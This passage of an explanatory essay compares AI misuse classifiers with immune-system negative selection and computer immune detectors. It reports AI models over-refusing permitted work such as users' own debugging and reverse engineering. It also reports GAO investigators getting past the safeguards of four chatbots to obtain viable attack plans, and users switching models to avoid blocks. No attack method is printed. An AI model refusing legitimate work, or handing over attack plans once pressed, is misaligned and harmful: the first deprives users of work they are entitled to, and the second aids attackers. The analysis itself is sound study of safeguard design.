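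Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that Codex doesn't prohibit reverse engineering and that nobody should lose an account just for doing it. He said the blocks were largely accidental, the result of difficult decisions about where to draw safety boundaries, and that OpenAI was fixing the problem. Anthropic says it blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Users see the same refusal either way, but the remedies differ. OpenAI can correct a mistake by retraining a classifier. To reduce deliberate overblocking, a developer has to accept more risk or find a better way to tell requests apart.

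The threshold should also depend on the penalty. A false alarm that sends someone to a weaker model does much less harm than one that closes their account, so a company should require far stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

Anthropic's users reported similar trouble with Opus 5.5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), a former staff member found on October 31 that the model refused to run checks on his own software that it had run before. He switched to Opus 4.8 and continued. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports online complaints that Claude had refused to analyse a simple Windows crash report or review the security of users' own games. Anthropic's July rules class debugging as benign, so if the crash report complaint is accurate, that refusal was a false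 positive even by the company's narrow definition.

Some refusals had nothing to do with the sensitivity of the cyber classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that it had told Claude Code, its coding tool, not to recreate other people's games when using Opus 5.5, to protect copyright and similar rights. The complaints also can't show how common false alarms are, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post about them.

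Users blocked by one model's safeguards can switch to another model. Security consultant Matt Brown used GLM 5.3, which anyone can download and run, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank. He said overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to buy his own hardware. Attackers can also switch models, though the one they switch to may be less capable.

### Checking who is asking

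Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted security professionals more access because permission separates a penetration test from an attack. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, introduced on October 6, reserves the most advanced hacking abilities for approved organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI gives unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

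Identity checks might have made the June withdrawal unnecessary for most customers, since Anthropic shut out Americans only because it couldn't tell who they were. But knowing who a customer is doesn't show which systems they have permission to attack. A qualified tester may have a contract covering only one company's network, and a thief who steals a verified account gets its privileges. A stronger check would require proof of permission for each job, such as evidence that the customer controls the system under test, but that would add work to every job.

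This burden is likely to affect people without an employer to vouch for them the most. Many vulnerabilities are found through bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic classifies this work as high-risk, so a student or freelancer who can't get approval has to use a weaker model. At a large security firm, the effort of one application can benefit many employees.

Vetting can also let in the wrong applicants. The US government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Herrera and Nolan cite the Washington Post's report that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Some news accounts named a company, which denied any such link. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.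 The developer and the government disagreed about whom to trust even though there were far fewer applicants than a public programme would have.

Anthropic is also trying an approach that depends less on trust. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that malicious users can do less if they receive only a specific result, such as a security alert or a patch (a correction to faulty software), and can't instruct the model directly. Approving the wrong person then does less harm, so the checks can be less strict. Some risk remains because, as Anthropic notes elsewhere, attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a patch.

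### Tests that found only misses

On November 18, while users were complaining that too many requests were blocked, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published evidence that safeguards blocked too little. Its staff had secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), they randomly assigned two of the models to a scenario involving explosives and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four models' safeguards triggered at some point, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each model in less than 12 hours.

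GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable. Its experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation and was about to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, called for legislation.

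These results are a reason to take misses seriously, but a developer can't use them to decide how to set a cyber classifier. Neither scenario tested help with hacking, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare companies. The tests also used earlier models. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later repeated the requests behind 325 responses with GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Nobody outside OpenAI verified this, and a real attacker would reword the requests that failed.

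GAO looked for dangerous answers and didn't measure how often the same safeguards blocked harmless questions, so its tests could show that a safeguard missed attacks but not that it was too sensitive. Anthropic questioned whether the models had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Without that comparison, the tests don't show how much harm a stricter safeguard would have prevented.

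## The immune system

Natural selection shaped the sensitivity of the immune system, so its errors can't come from an operator's fear of blame. An immune system needs coverage, which is the share of possible pathogens that at least one of its cells can recognise. It also needs tolerance, which means not attacking the body it protects. Gaps in coverage lead to missed infections, and failures of tolerance lead to false alarms, which can cause autoimmune disease. The smoke-detector principle explains frequent false alarms in defences that do little harm, such as coughing, but an attack on the body's own organs can do permanent damage.

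Most cells cut up some of their proteins and display the fragments, called peptides, on their surface. T cells, a type of white blood cell, check these peptides. If a virus has infected a cell, some of the peptides come from the virus, and a killer T cell whose receptor binds one strongly enough can destroy the cell.

The body can't make a separate T cell for every peptide. Yates (2014), in *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, estimates that one type of peptide-displaying molecule could present about 10 billion different peptides, while a mouse has about 50 million killer T cells that haven't yet met a pathogen. Each T cell therefore has to respond to many peptides. The body also makes T cell receptors by rearranging genes at random, so many of the receptors bind the body's own peptides.

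### Testing T cells in the thymus

New T cells go through two tests in the thymus, an organ in the chest:

1. Cells in the thymus display the body's own peptides. A T cell that can't bind any of these displays dies, because its receptor probably doesn't work. About 75% to 80% of cells fail this test, called positive selection.
2. A T cell that binds one of the body's peptides too strongly usually dies as well. Some become regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. Most estimates are that 20% to 50% of the remaining cells survive this test, called negative selection.

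According to Yates, at most about 5% of the cells that start the process finish it.

The second test works only if the thymus displays the right peptides. Every cell makes certain basic proteins, but many other proteins occur in only one or two tissues. These tissue-specific proteins are the immune system's equivalent of rare legitimate events. A T cell tested only against common proteins could leave the thymus, encounter a harmless protein in the brain for the first time, and attack it.

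A gene called AIRE reduces this risk by making cells in the thymus produce many proteins that otherwise occur only in particular tissues. One is myelin oligodendrocyte glycoprotein, part of the insulation around nerve fibres. In mice, T cells that attack it cause a disease resembling multiple sclerosis.

People without a working AIRE gene can develop autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1, in which the immune system attacks several organs, often including the parathyroid and adrenal glands. This can happen even if their T cells are no more sensitive than other people's, because the cells encountered too few rare harmless examples in the thymus. The malware classifier trained without programs from one compiler raised false alarms for the same reason.

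Even a healthy thymus tests T cells less thoroughly against rare proteins. According to *B7-CD28 co-stimulation modulates central tolerance via thymic clonal deletion and Treg generation*, the thymus removes most T cells that react to proteins found everywhere, but only some of those that react to proteins it displays rarely. During the test, a T cell may meet about 240 of the cells that display proteins. If one in 100 of these cells shows a particular peptide, the T cell has a 91% chance of meeting that peptide at least once. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is 21%.

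### How a small sample can be enough

In *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) estimated that a T cell meets between 20,000 and 200,000 of about 426,000 relevant peptides from the body. They compared gene activity in the thymus with activity in 29 other tissues and found that only 0.6% of the peptides were missing from the thymus. Peptides that were common in other tissues also tended to be common in the thymus.

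In their model, a T cell population can avoid reacting to 90% of the body's peptides, weighted by how common they are, even if each cell samples only 10% of them. This is possible because similar peptides tend to bind the same receptors. A receptor that best fits one of the body's peptides also binds 44 others on average. If each of those 44 had a 10% chance of appearing in the cell's sample, the cell would miss all of them only about 1% of the time, whereas a cell that binds just one of the body's peptides would miss it 90% of the time.

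The model is therefore least reassuring about peptides that are rare or unlike any other in the body. Meyer and colleagues note that peptides common in a tissue but scarce in the thymus are known targets of autoimmune disease. They used gene activity to estimate how common peptides are, rather than measuring the displayed peptides directly.

### Why stricter deletion leaves gaps

In the same model, 52.8 million of the 64 million possible receptors bind at least one of the body's peptides. Deleting every T cell with such a receptor would leave only 17.5% of the receptors to recognise pathogens.

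A simpler model that Yates describes shows how this limits sensitivity. Let r be the share of all peptides that one T cell responds to, and N the number of the body's own peptides that it must ignore. The cell survives negative selection with probability

(1 − r)^N

A T cell's expected contribution to coverage is roughly r times its probability of survival. Making T cells more sensitive increases r, so each survivor recognises more pathogens, but fewer cells survive. The product is highest when r is about 1/N, when 37% of cells survive.

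Suppose that N is 10,000 and that 100,000 different T cells have passed positive selection:

| Peptides that one T cell responds to | T cells that survive | Foreign peptides that at least one survivor recognises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90,500 | 60% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,700 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,800 | 97% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 13,500 | 93% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 670 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

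Raising sensitivity above one in 10,000 reduces the number of pathogens caught, because the thymus deletes too many T cells. In the million-event example, lowering the threshold always catches more attacks because the operator accepts the extra false alarms, but in this model the thymus removes any T cell that would cause a false alarm.

The gaps in the table apply to single peptides, but most pathogens have many. If a pathogen displays ten unrelated peptides, T cells that recognise 29% of foreign peptides will recognise at least one of the ten about 97% of the time.

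George, Kessler and Levine (2017), in *Effects of thymic selection on T cell recognition of foreign and tumor antigenic peptides*, studied the trade-off in a more detailed model, in which how strongly each receptor binds each of the body's peptides is random. When they set the deletion threshold so that the share of surviving cells matched experimental estimates, the production of T cells that survive and can recognise foreign peptides was close to its maximum.

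This is weaker evidence of fine tuning than it may seem, because any threshold in the usual range of estimates looks nearly optimal in the simple model. The contribution to coverage is 87% of its maximum if 20% of cells survive negative selection and 94% if half do. The measure also leaves out the harm of autoimmune disease, so it can't show whether the immune system strikes the best balance between that harm and infection.

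### Pathogens that look like the body

The simple model treats the body's peptides and foreign ones as unrelated. In *How different are self and nonself?*, Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022) found that the sequences of both follow nearly the same statistical pattern. If the body's peptides outnumber foreign ones ten to one, a rule based on that pattern, even one strict enough to flag only the most obvious thousandth of the foreign peptides, would be right in only about half of its alarms.

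More than 0.1% of the peptides in human viruses are identical to a human peptide, and more than 1% differ by a single amino acid. A virus with 10,000 peptides would have about ten exact matches and 100 near matches. These matches can arise because viral and human proteins face many of the same physical constraints, even if the virus hasn't evolved to imitate the body.

T cells can still tell many of these peptides apart because the human body contains only about 10 million of the roughly 500 billion possible peptides of this length. The thymus can remove cells that react to those particular peptides and leave cells that react to similar ones. Mayer and colleagues argue that the immune system should concentrate on foreign peptides very similar to the body's own, because these are the most common. Deleting every T cell that reacts even weakly to the body would leave gaps in the detection of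 these foreign peptides.

Their argument is supported by a database of immune responses, in which foreign peptides one or two amino acids away from a human peptide are more likely to provoke a response than peptides three or more away. Koncz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-mediated positive selection of T cells sets an obstacle to the recognition of nonself*, offer another reason why T cells overlook very unfamiliar peptides. Positive selection keeps only T cells that can bind the body's own displayed peptides, and those cells may be poor at recognising anything very different.

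### Self-reactive cells that survive

Experiments confirm that negative selection leaves many self-reactive T cells alive. According to *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage*, one research group proposed that up to 4% of a mouse's killer T cells outside the thymus react to its own peptides. In human blood, T cells that recognise certain human peptides are about as common as those that recognise certain foreign ones.

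Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, describe less direct evidence. If negative selection removed every cell with a dangerous receptor, a classifier should be able to learn which receptors get a cell removed. Camaglia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development*, and their classifiers couldn't distinguish the receptors of dying cells from those of mature cells. But some of the dying cells may have died for other reasons, and the researchers analysed the two halves of each receptor separately, which could have hidden a real difference.

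Estimates of how thoroughly the thymus tests each T cell also vary widely. Mora and Walczak cite a calculation that a T cell meets about 7,000 of the body's peptides, or 2% to 10%. Meyer and colleagues give a range of roughly 5% to 47%. Even at 47%, any one cell would not be tested against most of the body's peptides.

### Safeguards after the thymus

A T cell that has never been activated usually needs a second signal before it can attack. The cell displaying the peptide provides this signal through B7 molecules, which bind to a molecule called CD28 on the T cell. Displaying cells produce more B7 when they detect signs of infection. If a T cell binds a peptide without the second signal, it can enter an unresponsive state called anergy.

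In the million-event example at threshold 3, suppose the second signal accompanies 90% of attacks and 1% of rare legitimate events, regardless of their scores. Requiring the signal would prevent 99% of false alarms on those events and reduce the attacks caught from 8.4 out of ten to about 7.6. Raising the threshold enough to prevent as many of those false alarms instead would reduce the attacks caught to about 0.6.

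The second signal is less reliable during an infection. Inflamed tissue displays the body's own peptides alongside those of the pathogen, so a self-reactive T cell there can receive both signals. B7 and CD28 also act earlier, in the thymus, where they help delete T cells and produce regulatory T cells.

Regulatory T cells provide another safeguard. In an experiment on mice, *A broad range of self-reactivity drives thymic regulatory T cell selection* (2012) found that a T cell had to react to the body about 100 times as strongly to be deleted as to become a regulatory cell. A T cell that reacts too weakly to be deleted can therefore help to restrain others. A computer model in *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations by Regulatory T Cell Suppression* suggests that regulatory cells can prevent attacks on the body even when T cells bind its peptides and foreign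 ones with similar strength. Mora and Walczak caution that regulatory cells are only about 5% to 10% of the group of T cells they belong to, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

T cells may also need other T cells to respond with them. Activated cells release interleukin-2, which helps them multiply, and a few cells may not release enough. In a 2013 model that Mora and Walczak discuss, about 40 cells must respond before an attack starts. Negative selection leaves 10 to 30 cells that react to each of the body's peptides, while 50 to 100 cells react to each foreign one. Later experiments found evidence for a threshold of roughly this size.

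Suppose the number of responding cells follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, with a mean of 20 for the body's peptides and 75 for foreign ones. Only about one in 19,000 of the body's peptides would attract 40 or more cells, and fewer than one in 200,000 foreign peptides would attract fewer than 40. The thymus could then leave about 20 cells that react to each of the body's peptides, and those cells would remain available to fight pathogens.

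Real numbers vary much more than this. Mora and Walczak point out that the number of T cells able to recognise a peptide before negative selection can differ tenfold or even a hundredfold between peptides. If 200 cells recognise one of the body's peptides and the thymus deletes half of them, the remaining 100 are still more than enough to start an attack. Agreement among cells therefore can't replace the other safeguards.

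### Negative selection in a computer

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, adapted negative selection to detect changes in computer files, such as those caused by viruses:

1. The program divides the protected data into strings of equal length.
2. It generates random strings and discards any that match a protected string.
3. It keeps the rest as detectors and regularly compares them with the data. A match means that the data have changed.

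Two strings match if they agree at enough adjacent positions. In one of the paper's examples, the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two adjacent positions must agree. The program discards 1000 and 1100, because both match 0000, and keeps 1101.

Only 1101 is a valid detector among the 16 possible strings. It matches eight of the 12 strings outside the protected data, so it would catch a change to any of those eight. It would miss a change to 0010, 0110, 1000 or 1010, and more detectors can't be added to catch these changes because no others are valid.

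| Adjacent positions that must agree | Valid detectors | Changed strings they can catch (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

As with T cells, fewer detectors survive when each one responds to more strings. The best level of responsiveness is also similar. Forrest and colleagues found that generating detectors takes the least work when the chance that two random strings match is about one divided by the number of protected strings.

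Suppose that 0000 is legitimate but so rare that it doesn't appear in the training data. When two positions must agree, the program also keeps 1100 as a detector, which raises a false alarm whenever 0000 occurs. But 1100 also catches 1000, so the detectors now catch nine of the 12 changed strings. Adding 0000 to the training data would prevent the false alarm but would let 1000 through again.

A gap can also prevent a false alarm. If 1010 were another legitimate string missing from the training data, the detectors that require two positions to agree would not flag it. Those that require all four to agree would flag it, along with every other string missing from the training data.

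In a larger test, Forrest and colleagues protected 128 random strings of 32 bits with 46 detectors. The program had to generate about 35,000 strings to find those detectors, which caught 84% of changes to a single string. Real viruses were easier to catch because they changed many strings. Ten detectors found an infection in a DOS program in all 100 trials.

These tests didn't involve false alarms on legitimate data missing from training, because the program had a complete copy of the data it was protecting. Forrest and colleagues say the method is best suited to data that rarely change, unlike the activity on a company network.

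### Where the comparison with designed monitors fails

The thymus has an unusually complete source of harmless examples. Almost every cell carries the genes for nearly all of the body's proteins, so AIRE can make the thymus produce even those normally found in distant organs. Banks and AI developers have no complete list of lawful payments or legitimate questions about viruses, and both sets keep growing. The immune system has a similar problem with food and harmless microbes, which the body's genes don't encode.

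The immune system's categories don't always match what is harmful. *Learning the principles of T cell antigen discernment* (2025) argues that dividing everything into the body and foreign material is too simple. A cancer cell comes from the body, but killing it is useful, and its proteins may differ from normal ones by a single amino acid. A T cell that tolerates everything resembling the body would miss the cancer cell.

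People also inherit different versions of the molecules that display peptides, so a virus that avoids detection in one person may not avoid it in another. Forrest and colleagues copied this variation by giving each computer its own set of detectors. In one of their tests, a single set missed a change 26% of the time, so five independent sets would all miss it about 0.1% of the time. By contrast, an AI developer usually runs the same classifier for everyone, so a jailbreak that one person discovers may work for every user.

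The same body suffers the harm of both infections and autoimmune diseases, whereas a bank can impose the harm of a false alarm on a customer. But autoimmune disease affects natural selection only through survival and reproduction, so one that begins late in life may cause great harm and still exert little pressure on the immune system to become more tolerant.
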